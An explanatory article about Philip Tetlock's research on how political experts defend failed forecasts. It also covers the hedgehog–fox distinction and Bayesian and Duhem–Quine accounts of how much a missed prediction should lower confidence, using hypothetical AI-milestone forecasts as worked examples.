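# How expert forecasters defend their beliefs after missed predictions, and when the defense is justified

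## What a belief-system defense is

A belief-system defense is an argument that lets a forecaster accept that a prediction failed while keeping the theory behind it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock documented such arguments in studies that began in the 1980s. He asked specialists in world politics for predictions and later asked them how they interpreted the results. In 1988, some specialists on the Soviet Union expected the Communist Party to keep or tighten its hold on the country over the next five years. In August 1991, hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, the reforming Soviet leader. Their coup collapsed within days, and by the end of the year the Party had lost power and the Soviet Union had broken up. The specialists who had expected the Party to last tended to reply that the coup had almost succeeded, and that their prediction would have come true if it had.

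With this answer, the specialists granted that the Party had fallen but kept their understanding of how Soviet politics worked. That understanding is the core theory, the general view of how things work from which someone derives a forecast. Tetlock gave two examples from the Reagan years in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, an interview for the philanthropic movement Effective Altruism. Conservatives tended to think, like Reagan's UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, that the Soviet Union was a totalitarian system that would keep reproducing itself without changing. Liberals worried that Reagan was driving the Soviets back toward Stalinism. Both camps had to explain why they had not foreseen reforms as radical as Gorbachev's.

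A core theory seldom yields a dated prediction by itself. The forecaster has to add assumptions, and some of them are explicit. A conditional forecast is a prediction that an outcome will follow if stated conditions hold, such as "if the leadership stays united, the Party will still govern in 1993." Other assumptions go unsaid. A background condition is something the forecast silently takes for granted: that no war breaks out, say, or that the army obeys its orders. The whole prediction then looks like this:

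core theory + stated conditions + background conditions → outcome by a certain date

If the date passes without the outcome, it follows only that at least one premise of the forecast was false, or that the premises supported the outcome less strongly than the forecaster thought and made it only probable. A belief-system defense attributes the miss to something other than the core theory.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos described a research program as a hard core of assumptions inside a protective belt of auxiliary ones. People can give up parts of the belt and keep the core. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to their own field, where some scholars think long-range political forecasting is futile and others think it sometimes works. The skeptics could dismiss excellent results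 as a lucky streak or raise the standard for success, and the optimists could blame terrible results on a small sample or badly trained forecasters. Neither camp has said in advance what result would change its mind, and Tetlock and his coauthors think either could keep the dispute unsettled with virtually any dataset.

A forecaster can also respond to a missed prediction without using a belief-system defense. The forecaster can concede, saying plainly that the prediction was wrong and that the view behind it has changed, or can deny that the prediction failed. Tetlock (2005) describes both a denial and a defense in the argument over Iraq in *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of *Expert Political Judgment*. Supporters of the 2003 invasion had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction. When the troops found none, some supporters denied that the prediction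 had failed, saying that the regime had moved the weapons to Syria and that the search should widen. Others admitted that they had overestimated the arsenal but said it had been prudent to do so. Only this second group was using a belief-system defense in the strict sense, although in practice people move between the two positions.

### When a prediction counts as missed

Suppose two forecasters are predicting a milestone, meaning a stated AI achievement whose arrival anyone can check, such as an AI system passing a particular exam. One gives it an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2025, and the other says that it will happen by then. If no system passes in time, the second forecaster was wrong, but the first may have been right about the odds, because an 80% forecast allows for failure one time in five. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) make the same point about 90% forecasts in *Intelligent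 Management of Intelligence Agencies*. They say that a single case can prove an analyst wrong only if the analyst assigned a probability of exactly zero or one.

The first forecaster can still be criticized, but the criticism needs more cases. Tetlock and Mellers would check whether the events that an analyst rates at 80% happen about 80% of the time. If three unrelated forecasts at 80% all fail, bad luck is a weak explanation, because the chance of three such misses by luck alone is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

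For the 2023 study of long-range forecasts, researchers asked experts in 1988 and 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave a probability above 50% in 66 forecasts, and in 15 of those the event did not happen. A forecaster who had given each of the 66 events a 77% chance should have expected about 15 of them not to happen, so whether the 15 failures were mistakes or just the expected share of unlikely outcomes depends on the probabilities the specialists actually gave. A single failure at 80% still counts slightly against the theory behind the forecast, by an amount that depends on what rival theories led people to expect.

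Public forecasters rarely give a probability, which makes their defenses harder to judge. "Will" can mean "certainly" or "I would bet on it," and words that sound more careful are no clearer. Tetlock and Mellers note that a reader of an intelligence report cannot tell whether "quite possible" means one chance in ten or seven in ten. It is fairest to read a flat "will happen by 2025" as close to certain, because nobody can recover a probability the speaker never gave, and a forecaster who meant 70% could have said so.

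A lapsed date is a date by which someone predicted a milestone that then did not arrive. The event may still happen, so the forecaster can keep the prediction and move the date. An early arrival is a milestone that comes before a forecaster thought it likely, such as an achievement given a 5% chance by 2025 that happens in 2024. The dispute then tends to be about whether what happened was really the milestone in the forecast.

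Settling that dispute requires a resolution rule, a test fixed in advance that decides whether the prediction came true. A good rule passes what forecasting researchers call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future perfectly could answer yes or no without asking what the question means. "An AI system will score above 90% on this exam by December 31, 2025" comes close to passing. "We will have AGI by 2027" falls well short, because AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI able to do most intellectual work a person can, and the clairvoyant would need to ask which work, how well, at what cost, and whether one system has to do all of it.

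Forecasters never need to defend vague claims, because no outcome clearly proves them wrong. Tetlock and Mellers made up a typical intelligence estimate about North Korea, full of phrases like "quite likely" and "raising the possibility." An analyst could later present it as foresight whether the regime carried on as before, attacked Seoul, or opened up its economy. The same is true of the claim that AGI is "possible this decade." The study of defenses therefore has to start from predictions with dated milestones, which can clearly be missed.

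Even a carefully worded forecasting question leaves some room for argument. The nuclear question in the 2023 study asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. Critics could reasonably argue that India should have counted as a declared nuclear power years before its 1998 tests. Tetlock and colleagues tested this objection by rescoring the forecasts that way, and found that the change made no difference to five-year accuracy.

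### The catalogue

Tetlock's 1998 paper *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* lists four defenses. A 1999 paper adds a fifth, the claim that world politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast. By his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, the list had grown to seven, and LeCompte sets them out in order in a chapter-by-chapter review of the book.

| Defense | What the forecaster argues | In the list since |
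|---|---|---|
| Conditions were not met | The forecast depended on an "if," and the "if" never came about | 1998 |
| Outside shock | An event from outside the theory changed the outcome | 1998 |
| Close call | The predicted outcome nearly happened | 1998 |
| Off on timing | The event is still coming and only the date was wrong | 1998 |
| The world is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast such things, so this failure means little | 1999 |
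| "I made the right mistake" | Given the stakes, it was safer to err in this direction | 2005 |
| An unlikely outcome occurred | The odds were right and the long shot came in | 2005 |

These defenses are worded differently in different accounts. LeCompte describes the first defense as a complaint that the test of the forecast was logically flawed, which is broader than saying that a condition was not met, and calls the last one simply bad luck. In Tetlock's *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, some Iraq hawks used the "right mistake" defense, arguing that overestimating Saddam Hussein was the prudent error given the fragmentary but ominous signs of his intentions. Others told their critics to be patient because the weapons would turn up, which is a clear example of the off-on-timing defense.

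Some defenses are easier to check than others. A critic can usually find out from the record whether a condition held or a shock struck. The off-on-timing defense makes a new prediction, which can eventually be tested if the forecaster names a new date. A close call takes more judgment to assess, because it is a claim about something that did not happen. The 1998 list consisted of these claims about events.

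The defenses added later shift the argument away from the events. A forecaster who says after a miss that the world is unpredictable has to say the same about any successes, and few volunteer to do that. "The right mistake" defends a decision more than a forecast. Preparing for a danger with only a 10% chance of happening can be sensible, but the forecast should still have been 10%. Tetlock and Mellers want analysts in intelligence agencies to supply the probabilities and elected officials to decide which kind of error would be worse. Only forecasters who allowed for an unlikely outcome can use one as a defense. A forecaster who said an event "will" happen and later says the odds were 80% has changed the forecast.

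All three lists omit the self-negating prediction, which fails because people heard it and acted to prevent the outcome. This argument matters a good deal in debates about AI. Tetlock did not measure it as a defense in 1998, but he and Barbara Mellers later discussed "self-negating prophecies" in their work on intelligence agencies. Their example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. If someone in an agency had held usable information about the plot, they write, the attacks would not have occurred. An analyst who had warned of the attacks would then have made a prediction that did not come true. Tetlock and Mellers present this as a hazard of intelligence work and do not report how often experts have used it to excuse a miss.

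### Why a defense can be true

The reply about the 1991 coup contains two claims. The first is that the plotters came close to winning, which historians can investigate by asking what the conspirators planned and how army units responded. The second is that a successful coup would have kept the Party in power until 1993, which requires a judgment about events that never happened. If both are true, a specialist who gave the Party an 80% chance of surviving may have had a good theory and an unlucky result. A specialist who called its survival certain has a weaker defense, because the coup could have gone either way.

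Tetlock heard something similar about South Africa. Observers who in the late 1980s had expected white minority rule to continue tended to say that it would have continued if the two sides had not been led by two exceptional people, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. This belief is convenient for them, but it is also a serious historical argument that people who never made a forecast could make.

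For this reason Tetlock cautioned in 1999 against dismissing all such replies as "transparently defensive post hocery," since each could be correct in some cases. His 2002 chapter *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* separates three questions: how much experts who were wrong rely on defenses, how well the defenses preserve their confidence, and whether the defenses are rational. The first two are about the experts, and surveys can answer them. Tetlock found that experts who had been more confident beforehand used more defenses, which suggests that some of them had a reputation to protect. But that pattern doesn't show whether a particular defense is correct. Two specialists may both say that the coup nearly succeeded, one after studying the soldiers' behavior that August and the other only to save face. Their motives don't affect whether the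 claim is true, and checking it requires evidence about the coup itself.

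## How the defenses were measured among political experts

To measure how far experts rely on these defenses, Tetlock needed specialists who had recorded their predictions before the events. For the second of the two studies in his 1998 paper, he used five-year forecasts by 38 specialists on the Soviet Union, 26 on South Africa and 29 on Canada. The Soviet and South African forecasts dated from the late 1980s. The Canadian ones came a few years later, when it was unclear whether Quebec, the mainly French-speaking province, would secede. The specialists said which outcome they thought most likely and how confident they were in it.

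After the five years, Tetlock re-interviewed roughly 73 of the 93 specialists (about 78%). He presented the defenses as statements and asked them to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 9. Specialists who had predicted correctly also rated the statements. Their ratings serve as a baseline, because anyone who knows a country well might find some of the claims plausible. Three of the comparisons show how much the pattern varied from case to case.

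| Defense | Country | Mean rating, wrong forecasters | Mean rating, right forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close call | Soviet Union | 7.0 | 4.1 |
| Off on timing | Canada | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Off on timing | South Africa | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The midpoint of the scale is 5, so the Soviet specialists who had been wrong mostly agreed that a different outcome nearly happened, while those who had been right tended to disagree. The gap was wider for Canada. Specialists who had expected the country to break up agreed, almost as strongly as the scale allowed, that it still would. They had some evidence for this, since Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by little more than one percentage point in October 1995 and a separatist party went on governing the province. But nearly three decades after the forecast period ended, Quebec is still part of Canada.

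None of the South Africa specialists used the timing defense, probably because it didn't fit what they had predicted. Those who were wrong had mostly expected white minority rule to continue or become more oppressive. In 1994 South Africans of all races voted, and Nelson Mandela became president. To claim that only the date was off, a specialist would have had to expect white minority rule to return. The timing defense is easier to use after predicting a change that hasn't happened, because the forecaster can say it is still coming.

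In the South African case, experts whose forecasts were wrong rejected a poor argument about as firmly as their colleagues did. This is also evidence against the idea that experts will accept any excuse for a missed prediction.

### Confidence after the miss

The specialists were far too confident in their predictions. Those who put their confidence at 80% or more were right at most 40% of the time. When Tetlock later asked how confident they were in their reading of the events, the specialists who had been wrong were almost as confident as those who had been right, averaging 6.5 against 6.8.

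After their predictions failed, the experts were more dismissive of forecasting than they had been when they made the predictions. Bryan Caplan, an economist who discusses Tetlock's 1999 paper in *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, asks why experts who say that prediction is nearly impossible assigned such high probabilities in the first place. It can be reasonable to doubt forecasting after a miss, but experts who do should also become less sure of the theory that produced the forecast. On average, these experts' confidence in their theories barely fell.

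The 1999 paper helps explain why. Experts who had been wrong tended to keep their confidence if they defended themselves strongly and to lower it if they didn't.

Experts who were highly confident at first may have had good reason to use the defenses heavily, but only if their confidence was justified. Someone who gave an outcome a 90% chance has more to explain when it fails than someone who gave it 55%, and if the 90% was based on good evidence, it makes sense to suspect that something unusual happened. Caplan reports that experts in the 1999 paper who said they were at least 80% certain were right 45% of the time, so the group as a whole was overconfident, though some individuals may have had good grounds for their confidence.

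Neither hit rate is strong evidence of how overconfident experts are in general. All the Soviet specialists were forecasting the same event, so their errors were not independent, and the 1998 figure depends on events in just three countries. If the 1991 coup had restored the Party's power, many of the forecasters who were wrong would have been right. Tetlock later collected forecasts on many more questions, and in his interview for Effective Altruism he described milder overconfidence, with events that experts rate at 85% happening roughly 65% or 70% of the time. He added that some experts are considerably more overconfident.

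### Who defended most

Tetlock expected heavy use of the defenses to go with a particular style of thinking, and he measured that style in two ways. The first was a questionnaire on need for closure, which is a preference for reaching a firm answer quickly. Psychologists who study the trait say that people high in it tend to seize on the first explanation they find and keep it when contrary evidence turns up. Tetlock used eight items from a longer scale. Experts rated, for example, how much they disliked questions with many possible answers, and whether they usually made important decisions quickly and confidently.

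People don't always describe themselves accurately, so the second measure, integrative complexity, was based on what the experts wrote. It is the degree to which someone recognizes conflicting considerations and works out how they fit together. Tetlock asked the experts whether the 20th century had to be as violent as it was, and two raters scored the answers from 1 to 7. Experts who named only forces that pushed toward violence, such as nationalism and mass-produced weapons, scored 1. Those who also named forces pushing the other way scored 3. A 5 required some attempt to reconcile the two, and a 7 required placing the whole problem in a wider frame, for instance by asking whether humanity had been lucky or unlucky to get the century it did. The raters didn't know the hypotheses or who had written each answer, and their scores agreed closely, with a correlation of .85.

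Experts who scored high on one measure tended to score low on the other, and Tetlock merged the two into a single index of preference for closure and simplicity. Experts who scored higher on this index tended to agree more with the defenses, with correlations between .27 and .35 depending on the defense. These correlations are modest. Squaring them shows that the index and agreement with a given defense share between 7% and 12% of their variation. The estimates are also imprecise, since even if all 73 or so re-interviewed experts were included, a correlation of .27 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about .04 to .47.

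Experts who preferred closure also stayed more confident after a missed prediction. When Tetlock controlled for how strongly experts agreed with the defenses, confidence was no longer related to cognitive style. This is consistent with a preference for closure leading experts to use the defenses, which then protect their confidence. But the experts reported both their views on the defenses and their confidence after the events, so confidence could instead have led them to accept the defenses. Someone who is still sure of a theory for other reasons will naturally find it plausible that its prediction failed only narrowly.

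In his 2002 chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock describes overconfidence and clinging to beliefs as general tendencies among his experts, stronger in those who value simplicity and closure. Experts who scored low on this trait were not immune to these tendencies.

Experts with a low need for closure also had a weakness. In 2001 Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow published experiments on how experts judge the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war. For each day of the crisis, experts estimated the chance that it would end violently. Those who had first considered specific ways in which events could have gone differently continued to see a violent ending as possible until later in the crisis. Experts with a low need for closure changed their estimates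 most. Such changes aren't necessarily a sign of open-mindedness, because breaking a possibility into vivid, detailed versions tends to inflate people's estimates, and the probabilities of the parts can add up to more than the probability of the whole. Experts with a low need for closure were more prone to this error than those with a high need.

### "I was not almost wrong"

Experts who cite a near miss to defend a failed forecast may reject one that casts doubt on their theory. Tetlock called this rejection the "I was not almost wrong" defense, and it was the subject of the first study in the 1998 paper. Experts can use it even when no forecast has failed. A historian or analyst who has a general account of why events had to turn out as they did may reject the suggestion that events could easily have turned out otherwise.

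One such account is neorealist balancing, the theory that states combine against a state that threatens to become too powerful. It implies that Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock asked experts how committed they were to such theories, then gave them counterfactuals that conflicted with the theories. One was that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if its air force had kept attacking British airbases and radar stations. Another was that the Soviet Union would have collapsed if the German army had made better use of local resentment of Stalin.

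An expert can dispute a claim like this in three ways. The first is to question the starting condition, by arguing that the Luftwaffe might never have been able to keep up those attacks. The second is to question the link to the result, since Britain might have held out anyway. The third is to question the importance of the result. A believer in balancing can grant that Germany might have won the battle but maintain that other powers would still have joined forces and defeated it later. Experts committed to a theory used all three replies more than less committed experts did. They used the first least and the third most, and those with a high need for closure were again the most ready to object.

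The popularity of the third reply makes sense because it requires so little change to the theory. The expert can accept every detail of the counterfactual and still insist that history would have returned to its course. It is also the hardest reply to check, since it concerns what would have happened years after an event that did not take place.

In the second study, if the 1991 coup nearly succeeded, then the specialists who expected the Party to survive were almost right, and those who expected it to lose power were almost wrong. The ratings of 7.0 and 4.1 can therefore be read another way. The lower rating may be the more accurate view of the coup, or it may come from people protecting a success. Caplan notes that in the 1999 paper the mistaken experts often said they had been almost right, while the correct ones very rarely conceded that they had been almost wrong. The two groups can't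 both have judged the coup accurately, and the ratings don't show which was closer.

Political sympathies had a similar effect. In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, Caplan reports that liberals in the 1999 paper thought fairly small events could have made the Soviet Union much better, and that conservatives thought the same about South Africa. Neither group had a consistent view of how much small events matter in history.

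The 1999 paper also reports an experiment in which Tetlock asked experts to imagine that researchers had found new historical evidence and to say how they would respond. Experts scrutinized the evidence closely when it contradicted their views and accepted it with little scrutiny when it agreed with them. Differences in the quality of the evidence can't explain this result, because Tetlock randomly varied which side the evidence favored. Some extra suspicion of surprising findings is reasonable, since they are more often mistaken, but it is much harder to justify checking only the unwelcome ones.

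### Limits and criticisms

The 1998 study's samples were small. Twenty-two percent of the experts were not re-interviewed, which left perhaps 30 specialists on the Soviet Union, 20 on South Africa and 23 on Canada. If about half of each group had been wrong, some of the averages come from only ten or so people. The experts who were not re-interviewed may also have differed from the rest. For instance, those embarrassed by a bad forecast could have been less willing to talk about it.

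Tetlock also supplied the defenses himself. Agreeing with a statement on a list is easier than thinking of it unprompted, so the ratings don't show how many experts would have used a given defense on their own, such as in an article or a lecture. They also can't be converted into frequencies, so a mean of 7.0 does not imply that 70% of the specialists believed in the close call. The baseline deals with part of the problem of prompting, because if the forecasters who were wrong had simply been going along with the interviewer's suggestions, those who were right should have done so too.

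Caplan thinks Tetlock's experts would have moderated their views if they had been betting money, and he put the probability of this at 75%. He bases this on a 2005 experiment in which the economists Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had people take vocabulary tests and choose whether to try for a prize by scoring in the top half of the group or by entering a lottery with a 50% chance of winning. When the test changed from easy, familiar words to unfamiliar ones, people's choices shifted from overconfidence to underconfidence. The shift was clear when the $10 prize was real and weak when it was imagined.

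Later evidence partly supports him. In a three-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, thousands of people predicted hundreds of events and had their accuracy scored. They were overconfident by only about 3%, and training combined with teamwork cut this to 1%. The participants differed from Tetlock's specialists and answered different questions, so scoring may not fully explain the low overconfidence. The result also concerns confidence before the event, and a forecaster who loses a bet can still insist afterward that the predicted outcome nearly happened.

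Caplan also objects to Tetlock's choice of questions. In *Tackling Tetlock*, a response to the 2005 book, he accepts that the average expert in the data forecast badly but argues that the sample was skewed toward difficult and controversial questions, and that experts would look better if the test also included matters on which they agree. The same objection applies to the study of defenses, because the Soviet Union and South Africa both went through upheavals that hardly anyone had expected. A claim that a few individuals or a few days in August changed everything is more plausible there than in a more stable country.

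In their study of long-range forecasts, Tetlock and colleagues write that reviewers of his 2005 book often exaggerated how poorly the experts had done. Tetlock told an interviewer at Effective Altruism that specialists know less about the future than they think, but that he does not consider them useless.

He was more careful about the defenses than many of his readers. He warned that any of them might be correct in a given case, and the same caution applies to the averages. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) gives this warning a theoretical basis. It shows that a perfectly rational reasoner can resist contrary evidence, a behavior psychologists often attribute to mental shortcuts or wishful thinking. When a theory's prediction fails, the supporting assumptions deserve some of the blame, and they deserve most of it if the theory was well supported and the assumptions were shaky. So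 the fact that wrong forecasters kept their confidence does not by itself show that they were irrational. The stronger evidence for bias is that they judged new evidence and near misses by different standards depending on whether the answer suited them.

### The case for single-theory thinkers

In the 2005 book, Tetlock recast the difference in thinking style as one between hedgehogs and foxes, terms he took from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many small things and distrust grand ideas, as Collins explains in a review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Foxes gave probabilities that were closer to how often events happened, and they better distinguished the events that would happen from those that would not. They were also more willing to change their minds.

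Tetlock also tested the defenses by scoring forecasts more generously, with partial credit for predictions that experts said had nearly come true or might yet do so. If hedgehogs missed more often than foxes but had better excuses, this credit should have brought the two groups' scores level. It narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In *In Defense of the Hedgehogs*, a 2011 essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, the economist John Cochrane agreed that economic forecasting isn't very good and that financial forecasting is next to useless. He blamed the system, not the forecasters, and called the unpredictability a good sign. In financial markets, at least, that follows from standard theory. If people could foresee a crash next month, they would sell today and the crash would come at once. Tetlock's experts tended to make a similar claim, that the world is unpredictable, after a miss.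 Cochrane's version is stronger because he states it as a general rule, which would apply to lucky hits as well.

Cochrane also thought Tetlock had tested the wrong skill. In his own summary of the essay, he says economists are poor at predicting what will happen but pretty good at predicting what effect a policy would have. He admires hedgehogs such as the economist Milton Friedman and Ronald Reagan because they based their conditional forecasts on a few clear principles.

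Dan Gardner and Tetlock replied in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* that the idea had merit but would be hard to test. Before anyone can score a forecast about a policy's effect, they must establish that the government adopted the policy exactly as the forecaster meant it. Governments usually adopt something close to it, and if the result disappoints, the forecaster can say that the conditions were not met, as experts in the 2005 book did.

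They also gave two reasons to doubt that Cochrane was right. Experts are no better or worse at predicting changes of policy or regime, the usual "ifs" in such forecasts, than at predicting the results. Experts also become less accurate as a forecast combines more events. People will rate a mass drowning in California caused by a collapsing dam as more likely than a mass drowning there from any cause, even though the second includes the first.

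Neither reason fully answers Cochrane's point. An economist may have no idea whether Congress will cut taxes and still know what a tax cut would do. The drowning example concerns the chance that two things both happen, but Cochrane means the chance of one thing given the other. The practical objection is more serious, because nobody can confirm a skill that can't be scored. The economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the same exchange, observed in *New Tests for Hedgehogs* that Tetlock's data don't cover everything, so hedgehogs can always claim that he missed the areas where they do better. To support that claim, they would need to name such an area and let someone else score their forecasts in it.

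Gardner and Tetlock thought a better argument for hedgehogs was that they make bold predictions. When something very surprising happens, such as a sudden economic collapse, some hedgehog has usually predicted it. But hedgehogs also raise many false alarms. Whether their successes justify the false alarms depends on how much harm a missed warning would do compared with a needless one, and Gardner and Tetlock regard that as a value judgment that can't be settled by accuracy scores.

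## How much a missed prediction should change a belief

Tetlock's mistaken experts ended up almost as confident in their reading of events as the experts who had been right. Whether they were too confident depends on how much the miss should have lowered their confidence. That in turn depends on how likely a miss was if their theory was true and how likely it was if some other theory was true.

For his 2005 book, Tetlock had experts make what he called reputational bets. Before an event, they said how likely an outcome was if their own theory was right, how likely it was if a rival theory was right, and how sure they were of their own theory. An expert who answers 80% to the first question and 30% to the second has accepted in advance that the outcome would count for the theory and that its absence would count against it. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, then gives how much the expert's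 confidence in the theory should change.

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power, and expects AI to automate a particular office job by a certain date. A rival thinks further progress depends on new ideas. The forecaster is 70% confident in the computing-power theory and 30% confident in the rival's. AI has an 80% chance of automating the job by that date if the computing-power theory is right, and a 30% chance if the rival's is. The date passes and people are still doing the job.

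There were two ways for this to happen:

- The forecaster's theory is right and the milestone failed to arrive anyway: 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14.
- The rival's theory is right and the milestone failed to arrive: 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21.

Suppose a forecaster is 70% confident in a theory. The prediction has a 20% chance of missing if the theory is right and a 70% chance if it is wrong. Before the outcome is known, there is a 14% chance that the theory is right and the prediction misses, and a 21% chance that the theory is wrong and the prediction misses, so the total chance of a miss is 35%. The theory is right in 14 of those 35 percentage points, so after a miss, the forecaster's confidence in it should fall from 70% to 40%.

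The theory isn't ruled out, but the forecaster should now think it more likely wrong than right. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025), a paper on how scientists reject theories, likewise treats refutation in general as a judgment about which theory better explains the evidence, rather than a logical contradiction between a theory and an observation.

A miss can even raise confidence in a theory, because the comparison is with a rival. If the milestone had a 90% chance under the rival theory, the two products would be 0.14 and 0.03, and the forecaster's confidence should rise to 82%. But the chance of a miss under the two theories combined would then be only 17%, and the forecaster should wonder whether both are wrong. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the theories someone has listed. For this reason, *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) distinguishes learning within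 a model from checking whether to expand or discard it.

### How far foxes and hedgehogs moved

Tetlock compared how much experts changed their beliefs with how much Bayes' rule required. When events went against them, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs about 19%. Collins and LeCompte both give these figures in their reviews of the book, and add that some hedgehogs became more confident after a miss.

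The book as a whole drew on about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Neither reviewer reports how many of those experts made reputational bets or how much individuals varied, so the percentages are better evidence of a large gap between the two groups than of its exact size.

LeCompte also gives the figures for successful predictions, after which hedgehogs moved 80% of the required distance and foxes 60%. In the example above, a hit should raise confidence from 70% to 86%. If foxes and hedgehogs moved by their average shares, they would end up here:

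| | Confidence after a miss | Confidence after a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 40% | 86% |
| Foxes | 52% | 80% |
| Hedgehogs | 64% | 83% |

Foxes were roughly as slow to learn from their successes as from their failures. Hedgehogs learned from their successes and largely ignored their failures, which is worse than being slow. If the rival theory is right, the milestone has only a 30% chance of arriving. A hedgehog gains about 13 points of confidence from a hit and loses about 6 from a miss. Since misses are a little more than twice as common as hits, the gains and losses almost cancel, and the hedgehog's confidence in the false theory stays at about 70% on average. A fox in the same position would lose nine or ten points on average, and someone following Bayes' rule would lose 16.

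Both groups also made a mistake before the event. Collins reports that experts almost always calculated the odds of an outcome as if their own view of the world were correct. In the example, the chance of the milestone is 80% only if the computing-power theory is right. The forecaster should announce 65%, which allows for the 30% chance that the rival is right (0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.30). An expert who leaves out this step sounds more certain than is justified. In the extreme case, an expert who is completely certain of a theory can't learn anything from a miss that the theory allows, because Bayes' rule leaves a confidence of 100% unchanged.

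Misremembering a forecast can also make the required change seem smaller. Many experts later claimed to have given what happened a higher probability than they had, and LeCompte notes that hedgehogs did this more than foxes. If the forecaster with the 80% estimate remembers it as 60%, the miss seems to require confidence in the belief to fall only to 57%, not to 40%. The forecaster could then apply Bayes' rule correctly and still give up less than half as much confidence as the original estimate required.

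Changing a belief too little does less harm when the theory behind it is good, but the hedgehogs' forecasts suggest that their theories were not. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces the book's accuracy index, on which random guessing scored −0.01, hedgehogs −0.025 and foxes 0.015. The foxes' advantage was real but small compared with that of the best statistical models, which scored 0.07. Hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than in other people's, possibly because specialists can more easily find facts to support the theory they already hold.

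Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs' extreme errors were in different directions and partly canceled out. Averaging the forecasts of many stubborn forecasters can therefore give a reasonable estimate, but this doesn't justify any one forecaster's stubbornness.

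### Dividing the blame

A forecaster who revises a belief too little may still have a defense, because the calculation so far has ignored background conditions. For example, perhaps the computing-power theory is correct and the milestone did not arrive because investors cut their funding.

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the same difficulty in physics more than a century ago. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later argued that people can always keep the belief they care about by blaming one of the other assumptions. Philosophers now call the difficulty Duhem's problem, or the Duhem–Quine thesis. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) asks how an experimental result changes the support for the theory and for the assumption that accompanies it.

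Logic permits a forecaster to keep the theory and blame the background conditions, but probability limits how much confidence in the theory can survive. In the strictest case, the theory and the conditions together guarantee the outcome, so if it fails to occur, they can't both be true. If that is all the forecaster learns, confidence should fall more in whichever was less certain beforehand. For example, a forecaster who was 70% sure of the theory and, independently, 90% sure of the conditions should now be 19% sure of the theory and 73% sure of the conditions. If the forecaster had instead been 90% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the conditions, those figures would fall to 78% and 13%.

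Gershman uses the classic example of Neptune to show that blaming an auxiliary assumption can lead to a discovery. In the early 19th century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory of gravity. The theory had an excellent record, but the assumption that astronomers already knew all the planets was weak, since they had discovered Uranus only in 1781. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier later tried the same defense for irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but the planet he proposed did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, which Einstein's replaced.

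The strict calculation leaves out how a failed prediction affects trust in the person who made it. The philosopher Michael Strevens recognized this, though he built his treatment of Duhem's problem around that calculation. He imagined a brilliant, controversial scientist who asserts both a theory and a prediction without giving her reasons. If the prediction fails, people who believed the theory on her word have a new reason to doubt it, whether or not the background conditions held. The same applies to anyone who holds a view about AI mainly because a famous forecaster does.

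John Dorling's earlier treatment asks how likely the result was under each combination of theory and conditions, and *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two approaches, prefers it. Dorling's method also suits forecasts better, since few theories of politics or technology guarantee anything. In the AI example, suppose funding had a 90% chance of holding up. If the computing-power theory is right, a miss has a 10% chance when funding holds up and a 90% chance when it collapses. The chance of a miss under the theory is then:

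(0.90 × 0.10) + (0.10 × 0.90) = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18

If the computing-power theory is right, funding therefore collapses in half of all misses. Even so, a miss should lower confidence in the theory from 70% to about 38%, because a miss has an 18% chance under this theory and a 70% chance under the rival's (assuming that funding doesn't affect the rival's figure). The 18% already includes the possibility that funding would collapse, so the forecaster can't count it again as an excuse.

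The result changes with how likely the collapse seemed beforehand:

| Chance of a collapse, judged beforehand | Chance of a miss if the theory is right | Share of those misses with a collapse | Confidence in the theory after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 1 in 12 | 26% |
| 10% | 18% | 1 in 2 | 38% |
| 75% | 70% | 27 in 28 | 70% |

If the forecaster thought a collapse had only a 1% chance, the collapse explains little of the miss, and the theory loses more credibility. The miss leaves the theory unharmed only if the forecaster had put the chance of a collapse at 75%. But someone who believed that would have given the milestone only a 30% chance, even with full confidence in the theory, and should not have predicted it.

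A defense protects a theory only to the extent that the defense was probable beforehand and made the miss likely. It can add at most the product of those two probabilities to the chance of a miss under the theory, so an excuse with a 1% chance beforehand can add no more than one percentage point. How much the miss should change the belief depends on how the total chance of a miss under the theory compares with the chance of a miss if the theory is false. A defense that would explain the miss equally well under a rival theory gives no reason to prefer either theory.

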